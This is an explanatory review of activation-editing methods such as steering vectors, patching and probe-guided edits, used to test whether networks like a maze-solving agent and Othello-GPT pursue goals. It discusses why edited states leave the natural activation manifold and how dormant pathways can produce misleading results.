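# Activation edits that put a neural network in states it never saw in training

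## How editing a network's picture of the world is used to test for a goal

Interpretability researchers use activation editing to study what goes on inside trained neural networks. They pause a network partway through a computation, change some of the numbers it has produced so far, let it finish, and compare the output with what the network produces without the edit. To test whether a network has a particular goal, they change the numbers that encode the state of its environment and check whether its behavior shifts as that goal would require. But the changed numbers may form a pattern that the network never produces by itself, and then it is hard to know what the behavior is evidence of.

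In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent that had learned to collect cheese in mazes. Its network receives a picture of the whole maze and outputs a probability for each possible move. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right five-by-five squares, so going to the cheese and going to the top-right corner would have earned much the same reward.

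Putting real cheese elsewhere partly separates the two habits. But *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that behavior alone leaves several explanations open. An agent that keeps missing the cheese may lack the skill to reach it, or may be heading sensibly for the wrong square because its internal map is wrong. An agent with some other goal might also collect cheese when doing so serves that goal. Researchers look inside the network to help tell these explanations apart.

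### Reading activations and changing them

A neural network computes in steps called layers, each of which turns the numbers from earlier layers into new ones. An activation is one of these numbers, or a vector of them, at a given layer while the network processes an input. A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and has one such vector for every token at every layer. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents this layout as a clickable grid for people without a technical background. Halfway through the maze agent's network, the activations form 128 sheets of 16 by 16 numbers, called channels, for a total of 32,768 numbers. Positions in each channel roughly correspond to positions in the maze.

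A world-state representation is the part of the activations that encodes the state of the environment. For the maze agent, it might be a few channels whose values are high where the cheese is and low everywhere else.

To find such a representation, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input and predicts some fact about the environment. The simplest kind, a linear probe, has one list of weights for each possible answer. For each answer, it multiplies every activation by its weight and adds up the products, then it picks the answer with the highest sum. A probe for the maze agent would classify each square as "cheese" or "no cheese". However, a probe can learn to compute the answer from raw information that merely passes through the layer. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked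 for plans inside an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. To check for this problem, they trained a second set of probes on the puzzle position alone and compared the two sets.

A good probe shows that a fact can be read from a network's activations. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) notes that this does not establish that the network uses the fact. Establishing that requires changing the activations.

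One way to edit a network's activations h is to add a steering vector v, a fixed direction, multiplied by a number λ called the steering strength. The network then continues from h + λv. Researchers usually compute v by averaging the activations over a group of inputs with some property and subtracting the average over a group without it, a method that *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) sets out formally. Mini and colleagues used a single pair of inputs. They ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, and called the difference in activations the "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector should give the later layers activations much like those for a maze without cheese.

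Patching replaces some of the activations in one run with those recorded in another run, called the donor. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the steps: run the network on the donor input and save its activations, run it on the input of interest, overwrite the chosen activations with the saved ones, and see how the output changes. The choice of donor determines what the edit changes. If a language model is completing "The Colosseum is in", a donor sentence about the Louvre changes the landmark, while an Italian version of the original sentence changes the language. In the maze, a donor with the same walls but the cheese in another place changes the cheese's location and ideally little else.

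Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, instead used their probe to edit the activations of a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. The probe predicts from the activations whether each tile is black, white or empty. They chose a target board and moved the activations in small steps, each in the direction that raised the probe's score for that board.

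### The edit-and-watch test

Suppose the cheese lies in the top-right corner of a maze, at square A. The researcher picks another open square, B, in the bottom right. She runs the network on a picture of the maze, stops at the layer where the probe finds the cheese, and edits the activations so that the probe places it at B. The rest of the network then computes a move. The cheese stays at A in both the real maze and the picture that enters the first layer. She repeats the edit at every step and watches where the agent walks.

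An agent that seeks cheese should walk to B. This is goal-consistent behavior, meaning behavior that would serve the supposed goal if the edited world state were true. An agent that merely heads for the top-right corner should still go to A, because nothing about the corner has changed, and so should one that follows a fixed route along the walls. B has to lie off the way to the corner, or all of these agents will pass through it. The agent's choice at the fork where the two routes split is the most informative. Mini and colleagues, who compare the route to the cheese with the route to the corner, call such a fork a decision square.

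The test also needs a comparison. Li and colleagues first recorded the moves their network predicted for the original board. Then they changed one tile in the activations and compared the new predictions with the legal moves on the changed board. For the maze agent, the natural comparison is the same agent in a maze with real cheese at B. If real cheese there doesn't attract the agent, there is no reason to expect edited cheese to.

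Other controls test whether the edit changes more than it should. Mini and colleagues also patch in the cheese channels from a different maze with its cheese in the same place. If those channels carry only the cheese's location, the agent should behave as before. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers* adds comparisons with random edits and with edits toward a wrong target, and it requires an edit to change the intended fact without corrupting the rest of the state.

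Loosely speaking, the test changes the network's belief about where the cheese is and leaves its goal alone. The goal, if there is one, lies in how the later layers turn that location into steps towards it. It therefore matters which representation the researcher edits. Bush and colleagues edited their Sokoban agent's plan, meaning the directions in which it was going to walk and push the boxes. If an agent carries out an edited plan, that shows the plan drives its moves, but not what the plan was for. If the researcher instead edits the cheese's location inside the network, the agent has to find its own way there, which arguably tests the goal more directly.

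### When the agent does not follow the edit

Suppose the agent walks to A anyway, or shuffles back and forth. Most obviously, this could mean that it never sought cheese. It could also mean that the edit left the network in a state its later layers cannot process, so that any goal it has cannot show. Training shaped how those layers handle activations from real inputs, but put no direct pressure on how they handle any others. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), a paper on how language models put a number on their own certainty, raises the general concern that an edit may act by disrupting the model as a whole, in which case its effects reveal little about the representation it was meant to change.

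According to *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025), all experiments of this type assume that the edited state is realistic for the network, and researchers often don't test this assumption. If it is false, the results can mislead in either direction. For example, an agent might walk to B only because the edit switched on a hidden pathway, which is a unit or circuit that is inactive on natural states of the relevant kind but becomes active and affects the output after the edit. The agent would then seem to pass the test, but through a mechanism it never uses in real mazes.

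### Unseen, unreachable, impossible

Researchers often describe a suspect state as "out of distribution" and leave it at that. The phrase covers three separate questions.

Whether a network saw a state in training depends on its training history, and a state it never saw can still be possible. The maze agent never saw cheese in the bottom-left corner during training, but anyone can draw that maze and feed it in. A useful network has to handle unseen states all the time. Othello has far too many possible games for a network to see more than a small fraction of them. For one of their networks, Li and colleagues also removed every game with a particular opening move from the training data. These were legal games, and they made up a quarter of all possible games.

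A state is reachable if some valid input produces it, whether or not that input occurred in training. Reachability therefore depends on which inputs count as valid. The maze agent's generator never produces a maze with two pieces of cheese, but a researcher can paint in a second piece if any picture of the right size counts as valid. Mishra and colleagues study reachability in language models, where the inputs are prompts. The set of prompts is countable, so prompts can produce only countably many activation patterns. Because the space of activations is continuous, nearly all of its points are unreachable. Adding a steering vector to a reachable point will almost surely produce an unreachable one.

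Taken strictly, nearly every steering edit puts the network in a state it never saw in training, including tiny edits that have no effect. It is more informative to measure how far the edited state is from the natural states, which are the activations that ordinary inputs produce. These lie in a limited region that researchers also call the activation manifold, and a state is off-manifold if it is far from all natural states by some stated measure. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) fits a smooth curve or surface through natural states and compares edits that stay on it with edits that leave it.

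Whether an edited picture describes a possible world depends on the rules of the environment, not on the network. In Othello, four discs occupy the central tiles from the start and no disc ever leaves the board, so a position with an empty central tile cannot arise. Li and colleagues assembled a set of positions that legal play cannot reach and called it "unnatural". They were describing the boards, and the activations that encode such boards may or may not be far from natural states.

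If the training data obey the rules, any state seen in training is also reachable and possible. That leaves five combinations.

| Seen in training? | Does a valid input produce it? | Possible world? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Cheese in the top-right corner |
| No | Yes | Yes | Real cheese in the bottom-left corner |
| No | No | Yes | Bottom-left cheese that a researcher writes into the activations with a very strong steering vector |
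| No | Yes | No | A maze typed out as text for a language model, with the agent on two squares at once |
| No | No | No | Cheese channels from a donor maze, patched into a maze with a wall at that spot |

Cheese in the bottom-left corner appears twice, once real and once created by an edit, because very different activations can give the same probe reading for this ordinary location. If the agent goes to the real cheese but goes the wrong way after the edit, the location itself wasn't the problem, and the edited activations are the suspected cause.

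An impossible world can still produce activations that look normal. Arghal and colleagues give their language model its grid as text, one token per cell, so an experimenter can type in a second agent and the model will compute all its activations in the usual way. In the patched maze, every activation value comes from a real run and has an ordinary size, so a check on size or distance might well accept a state in which the cheese is inside a wall.

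### Three kinds of faulty edit

An edit can go wrong by describing an impossible state of the world, such as cheese inside a wall. It can also make the network's codes conflict, so that one group of channels encodes the cheese at B while another still encodes it at A. Or it can be too large, such as setting the number for "cheese at B" to fifteen times what real cheese would produce.

An impossible world state undermines the test more in some tasks than in others. If the cheese is inside a wall, no route leads to it, and it is unclear what a cheese-seeking agent ought to do, so the agent's behavior can hardly confirm or refute the goal. In Othello, the rules determine which moves are legal for any arrangement of discs, including arrangements that could never come about, so Li and colleagues could still identify the right answer.

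Conflicting codes arise when a network holds the same fact in more than one channel or layer and an edit changes only some of them. In the Othello network, later layers draw again on information from before the edit, so Li and colleagues repeated their edit at every layer from a chosen one to the last. The edited and unedited codes may each be normal on their own. Grant and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which an edit combines values that never occur together in natural states.

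Researchers often make oversized edits deliberately. Grant and colleagues mention published experiments that multiply a feature's value by as much as fifteen. A modest edit may have no visible effect while the rest of the network still encodes the cheese at A, and a stronger edit can override the old location. But this replaces the problem of conflicting codes with the problem of excessive size, and the probe is unlikely to reveal it. The probe was trained on natural states, and its output will indicate cheese at B for as long as the edit pushes in the direction it reads.

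## What proofs and small constructed networks show

An edit built entirely from activation values that a network produces can still put the network in a state it never otherwise reaches. Simple geometry explains why, and networks small enough to check by hand show when it matters.

### Why edits leave the natural states

Suppose a layer has only two activations, so that each of its states is a point on a plane, and suppose the natural states for some situation fill a disc of radius r. Grant and colleagues pick two points on the edge of the disc which, measured from its center, are (r, 0) and (0, r). If a researcher patches the first activation of (r, 0) into (0, r), the result is (r, r). By Pythagoras' theorem, this point lies r√2, or about 1.41r, from the center, which is well outside the disc even though each of its two values occurs in a natural state.

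Most patches in this disc are less extreme. A patch that takes the value a from one point and the value b from the other leaves the disc only when a² + b² is greater than r². If both points are equally likely to be anywhere in the disc, this happens a little under 10 percent of the time. The proof therefore shows that a researcher who patches enough pairs will eventually produce a state outside the natural ones, but it doesn't show that any particular patch does so.

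Grant and colleagues prove that patching values from one natural state into another never leaves the set of natural states only if that set contains every combination of the values its activations take separately. A researcher can build any such combination by starting from a natural state and patching in the wanted values one at a time, each from a natural state that has it. If no patch leaves the set, the finished combination must be in the set too. Among convex shapes, which contain the whole straight line between any two of their points, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition, so balls, ellipses and tilted boxes fail it.

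The natural states of a real network are unlikely to form such a box, because a layer computes all its activations from the same input. For example, the maze agent's training mazes never had cheese inside a wall, so a layer that encodes both has no natural states for some combinations of the two. Grant and colleagues also measured how far three common editing methods move language models from their natural states.

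### Why exact reachability is too strict a test

The mathematical result is stronger for steering. Because prompts are countable, a steering vector chosen at random will produce an unreachable state with probability one. But researchers compute their vectors from the network's own activations, and such a vector might lead from one reachable state to another. The cheese vector of Mini and colleagues does this in the maze it was computed from.

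Mishra and colleagues close this gap for language models and for steering vectors that average over at least two prompts on each side. They treat the squared distance between a steered activation and the activation from some other prompt as a function of the network's weights. If the network is built from smooth functions, the squared distance is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. A real-analytic function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights that a random draw has zero probability of landing in. So they only need to find one setting of the weights where the distance isn't zero, and they construct one for any pair of prompts. They use earlier work by Nikolaou and colleagues to extend the result from random initial weights to trained ones.

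They also consider a vector chosen to make the steered activation match another prompt's activation at one token. The match almost surely fails at the next token. Something similar should hold for patching, since copying a donor's vector into one token leaves the earlier tokens unchanged.

To check the theorem in practice, Mishra and colleagues tried to recover prompts from activations in three small language models, testing every token in the vocabulary at each position. The search recovered the prompt from unedited activations but failed at the first token when the activations were steered. When they instead took the closest token at each position, the tokens usually spelled out the original prompt. The steered activations were unreachable, but they were still closer to the original activations than to any others the search tried.

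Exact reachability is too strict to be a useful test, since even the weakest steering edit fails it. For an experiment, the size and direction of the departure from the natural states matter more. The theorem doesn't establish how close a prompt could come to a steered state. It also doesn't cover activations rounded to a few bits, although the search failed in a heavily rounded model too.

The choice of natural states for comparison also matters. Grant and colleagues compare an edited state with the natural states for the situation the edit is meant to create. If a researcher tries to move the cheese to B but the activations still look like those of an ordinary maze with cheese at A, the edited state is close to a natural state for the wrong situation.

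### Departures that later layers ignore

An edit's distance from natural states doesn't by itself determine whether it is harmful. Suppose the next layer uses two activations only through their sum. Raising one by 5 and lowering the other by 5 may produce a state far from any natural one, but the next layer's output will stay the same. If a layer multiplies the activations h by a matrix W, adding a change v leaves the result the same exactly when Wv = 0, because W(h + v) = Wh + Wv. The changes that satisfy this condition make up the null space of W.

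Grant and colleagues extend the idea of a null-space from a single matrix to any later part ψ of the network. Given a set X of states, the behavioral null-space of ψ contains every change v for which ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for all x in X. Usually ψ is everything from the edited layer to the output, so adding such a v to a state in X does not change the network's output.

Such a change is harmless to claims about what ψ does as a whole, but it can invalidate a claim about the steps inside ψ. In the example of the sum, the two activations contribute different amounts than before, so a researcher who measures their separate contributions will get the wrong answer even though the total is right. Grant and colleagues conclude that no single list of harmless departures can work for all purposes, because whether a departure is harmless depends on the claim.

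Their other harmless case involves a number that later layers do use. In terms of mazes, suppose later layers respond only to whether this number is positive, and it is usually near 1 in small mazes and near 3 in large ones. Patching in a 1 while the network processes a large maze creates a combination that never occurs naturally, but the output stays the same, and the claim that later layers use this number still holds.

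Grant and colleagues propose a way to check a particular edit. The researcher fits a flat surface through the natural states nearest to the edited state, then projects the edited state onto it. The difference between the edited state and its projection is the part of the edit that departs from the natural states. The researcher adds this difference to many other natural states and considers it harmless if the output barely changes in any of them. This check is sensible, but it covers only the states tested.

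### A unit that only the edit switches on

Grant and colleagues construct a small network in which a standard edit gives the expected answer for the wrong reason. Four activations, a, b, c and d, feed into three units. Each unit outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise, a rule called ReLU:

- unit 1 = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)
- unit 2 = max(0, b − 0.5)
- unit 3 = max(0, a + b − c − d)

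The network adds the three outputs to get a score. A positive score means class A, and a score of zero means class B. Each class has two natural states, or cases.

To turn B into A, the researcher subtracts the average of the two natural B states, (0, 0, 1, 0.5), from the average of the two natural A states, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). She then adds the difference, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each B state.

| State | (a, b, c, d) | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
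|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Edited B, case 1 | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Edited B, case 2 | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of the natural A states | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

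Judged by output alone, the edit works perfectly, since both edited states now count as A. In case 1, the whole score comes from unit 3, a hidden pathway that is silent for every natural state. The edit subtracted 0.5 from d, which was already zero, and the resulting negative value switched the unit on. In case 2, the score comes from unit 1, which natural A states also use, but it gets over its threshold only because d is still 0.5, whereas d is zero in natural A states.

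Grant and colleagues then project the edited state back onto the line between the two natural A states. The nearest point is their average, where unit 3 is inactive and the score is zero. They take this to confirm that the edit worked only because it left the natural states. They are right about unit 3, but the projection is a weaker check than it seems, because every other mixture of the two natural A states gets a positive score. An average of natural states need not be natural itself. A researcher who replaced B's activations with the average A state would see her edit fail, and she might wrongly conclude that these four activations don't determine the class.

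An extension of the example shows how the damage can be hidden in some contexts. It adds a third class, C, and a number v that represents the context (the rest of the input). For the edited B in case 1, the final scores are 0.25 for A, 0.25 for B and v − 0.5 for C, and ties go to A. If v is below 0.75, the network answers A, as the researcher intended. At v = 0.9, it answers C. No natural state leads to C at that value, because without unit 3 the score for C is v − 1, or −0.1.

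Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioral change. Ruling it out would require testing the edit in every possible context, which is rarely feasible. They recommend trying varied contexts and reporting any departure that falls outside the null-space. An edit to the maze agent could work in every maze a researcher tries and still send the agent somewhere else in the next one.

### A patch that works through a dormant direction

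A network without ReLUs can still respond to an edit through a route it never normally uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows this with three units that copy a number x to the output. The units take the values (x, 0, x), and the output is their sum with weights 0, 2 and 1. Only unit 3 carries x to the output. Unit 1 is disconnected, meaning it changes with the input but doesn't affect the output. Unit 2 is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is zero for every input.

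Patching unit 3 from the input 5 into the input 1 gives the state (1, 0, 5) and the correct output, 5. A researcher can also patch along a direction, which means measuring how far the donor's state extends in that direction and giving the recipient the same amount. One such direction points equally along units 1 and 2. The donor (5, 0, 5) and the recipient (1, 0, 1) differ by 4 in unit 1 and not at all in unit 2, and the patch splits this difference evenly, adding 2 to each unit. The state becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

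This is the right answer, although unit 3 still holds a 1. Patching unit 1 alone would do nothing, because the output doesn't depend on it. Nor would patching unit 2 alone, because the donor and the recipient have the same value there. Combining them works because unit 1 differs between the inputs and unit 2 affects the output.

Natural states have the form (x, 0, x), so neither patched state is natural. Both differ from the natural state (5, 0, 5) only by a vector in the null space of the output weights, so both produce the same output as that state. The output therefore can't show which patch used the network's own mechanism.

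Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, OpenAI's 2019 language model. They gave it sentences in which Mary and John go to the store and John hands a bottle of milk to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already found that components in layers 7 and 8 signal where the repeated name appeared, and that components in later layers use this signal to pick the other name. The layer-8 MLP, which processes each token's vector separately, sits between these two groups and contributes almost nothing to the task.

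Makelov and colleagues searched this MLP with distributed alignment search, which trains a direction until patching along it changes the output in the desired way. They wanted the model to respond as if the two names had swapped places. For comparison, they also trained a direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, in log-odds. A reduction of 100% would erase the preference, and a negative reduction means the patch strengthened it.

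| What they patched | Layer-8 MLP | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |

In the MLP, patching along the learned direction removed almost half of the model's preference for the right name, while patching everything the MLP computes made the model slightly more confident in that name. Removing the disconnected part of the direction also eliminated most of the direction's effect. In the residual stream, the direction had much the same effect with and without that part.

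An MLP can have many disconnected directions. This one computes 3,072 numbers per token, and a matrix then reduces them to 768, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions are in the matrix's null space. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which is hard to explain if such directions reflect something the MLP has learned.

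The same pattern appeared with facts. Patching along a direction in an MLP could make a model name the wrong city for the Eiffel Tower, and removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminated the effect. This helps explain why a method for rewriting facts in a model's weights can succeed in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

### The dispute over the illusion

Makelov and colleagues call these directions an interpretability illusion, but they admit that another description is possible. The MLP might contain two directions that both encode the position of the names, with opposite effects that normally cancel. Patching along one of them would then stop the effects from cancelling.

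Grant and colleagues give a small example of such a balance. The output is h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄. Without patching, h₁ and h₂ are always equal, so they cancel and the decision depends only on h₃ and h₄. Patching h₂ from the state (3, 3, −1, −1) into (1, 1, 1, 1) gives (1, 3, 1, 1). The output falls from 1 to −1, which flips the decision even though h₃ and h₄ haven't changed. This is the simplest form of a conflict of codes. Both groups of researchers think such exact cancellation is unlikely to be common in trained networks.

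Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" altogether in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They apply the check from the table to unit 3 of the three-unit network, the only unit that carries the input to the output. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 5 into 1 with the connected part alone raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, 20 percent of the full effect, so by this check the direction the network actually uses also looks like an illusion.

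That result, however, depends on whether the connected part is rescaled. The connected part is shorter than the original direction, which weakens the patch, and the original experiments rescale it to unit length. Wu and colleagues expect the rescaling to strengthen their point, but it does the opposite, and the patch then gives the full 5. It also gives 5 for the suspect direction, because this network's output depends on a single direction and both connected parts point along it. The three-unit network is too small for the check to separate good directions from bad ones. GPT-2's MLP passes on 768 dimensions, so the check can make a difference there.

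Wu and colleagues make a broader geometric argument that natural activations also vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a good direction will often have a disconnected part. This is true, and it means that a disconnected part alone does not show that a direction is bad. They also say that patches between inputs stay among the natural states by construction. That holds when a researcher copies a whole state, but not when she patches along a direction, as (3, 2, 1) shows.

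Wu and colleagues also find the evidence from GPT-2 weak. Patching along the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases, against 74.8 percent for the residual stream direction. They interpret the lower figure as a failure to find any relevant structure, and note that they had reached about 85 percent on a reasoning task in another model. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure log-odds because several components usually contribute to the answer. If three components each removed half of the model's preference for its original answer, together they would reverse it.

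Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. If a patch reveals a pathway that the network could use, Wu and colleagues regard that as a discovery about the network's causal structure. But a test for a goal is meant to show how the agent chooses its moves in real mazes, and a pathway that is active only under an edit is no evidence about that.

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) work out when patching along one direction can have a larger effect than patching the whole state. Let Δ be the donor's activations minus the recipient's, and let w be the gradient, which gives how strongly the output responds to each activation. Patching the whole state changes the output by about w · Δ, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. Patching along a direction d of unit length changes it by about (w · d)(d · Δ). The effects along a full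 set of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of patching the whole state, so one direction can have a larger effect than the whole only if the others together push the output the opposite way.

Their simplest example has two activations. The donor and the recipient differ by 1 in one of them, and the output depends only on the other. Patching both activations leaves the output unchanged. Patching along the diagonal between them moves each by one half and raises the output by one half, and patching along the opposite diagonal lowers it by the same amount. The decrease only undoes an increase that splitting the patch into diagonals introduced, which counts against interpreting the two effects as separate mechanisms that normally cancel.

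In the three-unit network, the same formula gives a direction that raises the output by about 8.3 when the inputs differ by only 4. Patching along this direction from input 5 into input 1 produces an output of about 9.3. A search that rewards larger effects will move toward such directions.

Tanyel and Ayvaz found that in six small language models, directions from distributed alignment search had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. When one of the models judged a movie review, replacing the whole state at the word "cherished" in layer 10 moved the answer 9 percent as far as replacing the entire review would have, while patching only the learned direction there moved it 86 percent as far. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained directions to match the effect of whole-state patching instead of rewarding a bigger effect.

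These results support Makelov and colleagues on the point that matters for a goal test, because the network itself doesn't produce the extra effect. But they don't provide a complete check. In the three-unit network, the suspect direction has exactly the same effect as patching the whole state, so comparing the sizes of the two effects wouldn't have exposed it.

### False successes and false failures

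The risk of a false success is especially clear when a researcher trains a direction until patching along it reliably makes the maze agent walk to B, then counts the walk as evidence that the agent seeks cheese. Even if the agent ignores cheese, the researcher may find a direction that affects its moves through a dormant route.

Edits that researchers build without looking at behavior, such as the average difference in activations between two groups of mazes, are less prone to this problem. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's experiments, average differences had effects close to those of whole-state patching. But the edit that switched on unit 3 in the ReLU network was also an average difference, so building an edit this way doesn't guarantee that it avoids the problem.

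An unnatural state can also hide a goal. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's experiments, the movie review called the film "sweet" and said the writer "cherished" it. Patching either word alone at layer 2 moved the model's answer only about half as far as patching the whole layer did, because the other word still expressed the original opinion. If the maze agent encodes the cheese's location in two places, editing only one of them could leave the agent walking toward A, or stuck between A and B, even if it seeks cheese.

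## Experiments with impossible boards and mazes in sequence models

Hand-built networks show that an unnatural state can mislead a researcher, but not how often this happens in trained networks. Board games are useful for studying this because a researcher can work out the legal moves even on an impossible board.

### Changing one disc in Othello-GPT

Li and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The network, Othello-GPT, has eight layers and computes 512 activations per move at each layer. It predicts the next tile played from only the list of earlier ones, without seeing a board or the rules. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for an untrained network. Memorized games can't explain this, because a version trained without games that began with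 one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02 percent.

The probe is a small two-layer network that predicts the board state from the model's activations for the latest move. It misclassified 1.7 percent of tiles when it used activations from the model's seventh layer, while the same kind of probe misclassified about 26 percent in an untrained network.

To flip a disc inside the network, they repeatedly apply this step:

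x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here x is the activations for the latest move, p(x) is the probe's output for them, and B′ is the target board, which differs from the real one in a single tile. L is a loss that falls as the probe assigns more probability to B′, and α is the step size. Training a probe reduces this kind of loss by changing its weights, but the edit keeps the weights fixed and changes the activations until the probe classifies the tile as black instead of white.

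Editing a single layer has some effect, but repeating the edit at successive layers works better because later layers also draw on information that the edit doesn't change. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) locates this information in the activations for earlier moves. In one example from Li and colleagues, the layer right after the first edit changed the disc back to its original color. Starting at the fourth layer worked best. An earlier start disturbs layers that don't yet represent the board reliably, and a much later one leaves too few layers to compute moves from the new board.

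They tested the method on 1,000 boards they classed as possible and 1,000 they classed as impossible. For an edited board with N legal moves, they took the network's N highest-ranked moves and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them. Each illegal move takes the place of a legal one, so it adds two to the count.

The average error was 0.12 on possible boards and 0.06 on impossible ones. The network's unedited predictions had average errors of 2.68 and 2.59 against the same target boards. Because a board with any mistake has an error of at least two, at least 94 percent of the possible boards and at least 97 percent of the impossible ones had no mistakes. The two sets contain different boards, so the lower error on the impossible ones doesn't mean that impossibility helps.

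The two sets may not have been cleanly separated. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, point out that flipping a disc with the original implementation can produce an impossible board. They trained their own Othello network, flipped one disc in each of 1,000 boards, and searched exhaustively for a legal game ending in each resulting board. They found one for 441 boards and established that none exists for 555. The search ran out of time on the other four.

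Their score compares the network's predictions with the right answers for the old board and the new one, looking only at tiles whose legality changes. It runs from −1 for a perfect match with the old board to +1 for a perfect match with the new one. A score of 0.8 means the predictions are nine times closer to the new answer than to the old. All three editing methods they tried scored between 0.79 and 0.84 on both possible and impossible boards. This is stronger evidence than the original benchmark and supports the same conclusion.

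### Why an impossible board can still be usable

One plausible explanation is that the network never needs to check whether a board could have arisen in play. A move in Othello is legal if it encloses an unbroken line of the opponent's discs, in any of eight directions, between the new disc and another of the player's own. This rule depends only on the current board, and most tiles are irrelevant to any given move. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, changing one tile altered whether a move was legal on only 2.12 tiles on average.

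If the network encodes each tile separately and its later layers check the lines one at a time, an impossible board is a new combination of familiar parts. Almost every ordinary game also soon reaches a new combination. This is an interpretation, since none of these experiments traced the whole computation from board to moves, but later work on how the network encodes tiles fits it well.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that Othello-GPT encodes each disc by whether it belongs to the player about to move. A linear probe classifies only about 75 percent of tiles correctly when the labels are black, white and empty, but up to 99.6 percent when they are "mine", "yours" and "empty". Each tile has its own directions, so a researcher can flip a disc by adding the new owner's direction to the activations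 at each layer, without gradient steps. The average error was 0.10 with the edit and 2.72 without it.

They also erased discs by adding the "empty" direction. This reduced the error from 2.73 to 0.02, so the network predicted almost exactly the right moves even though the edited boards were impossible. A game starts with four discs and each move adds one without removing any, so there are always t + 4 discs after t moves. Erasing any disc therefore produces a board that no game of that length can have.

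If tiles have separate codes, adding their edits together should also change several tiles at once. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) did this in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* and got close to zero errors. But they tried every combination of ten steering strengths for each test board, which would be 1,000 combinations for three tiles. Their result shows that a working combination usually exists, but not that a researcher could choose it in advance. They also counted a board as legal if it had no disconnected islands of discs, a test many impossible boards would pass.

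In a stricter test, Brodjian and colleagues changed one disc of each color at once on 1,000 possible and 1,000 impossible boards, using the same settings for all boards in a group. Scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.78 on the possible boards and from 0.72 to 0.76 on the impossible ones. Two discs is still a small change on a board of 64 tiles, and the results might differ for boards that are impossible in many places.

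### When the rules leave nothing to edit

The explanation above also implies that an edit should fail if one of the parts is new, not just the combination. Brodjian and colleagues tested simpler versions of Othello, one of which creates this situation. In that version, players follow the usual placement rule but never flip enclosed discs, so every game fills the same checkerboard in a different order. Each tile only ever receives one color, so the training games contain no information about what a disc of the other color would do there.

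In two other versions, players may place a disc next to any of their own discs, and only one of these versions has flips. For all four games, the table shows how well a linear probe reads the board, on a scale where 0 matches always guessing each tile's most common value and 1 means no mistakes. It also shows the better score of two editing methods that use probes, and the score of an "inverse map", a small network that learns to predict activations from a board. The researcher gives the inverse map the edited board and replaces all the activations for the latest move at one layer with its prediction.

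| Rules | Probe | Better probe-based edit | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 0.975 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Adjacent placement, with flips | 0.947 | +0.35 | +0.66 |
| Adjacent placement, no flips | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no flips | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.93 |

In the game where edits do nothing, a probe reads the board perfectly, even from an untrained network, because a disc's tile determines its color. The trained network does not need to encode color separately, so there is probably nothing for the edit to change. A researcher who trusted the probe might conclude that the edit had broken a representation, when the network never had one that it used.

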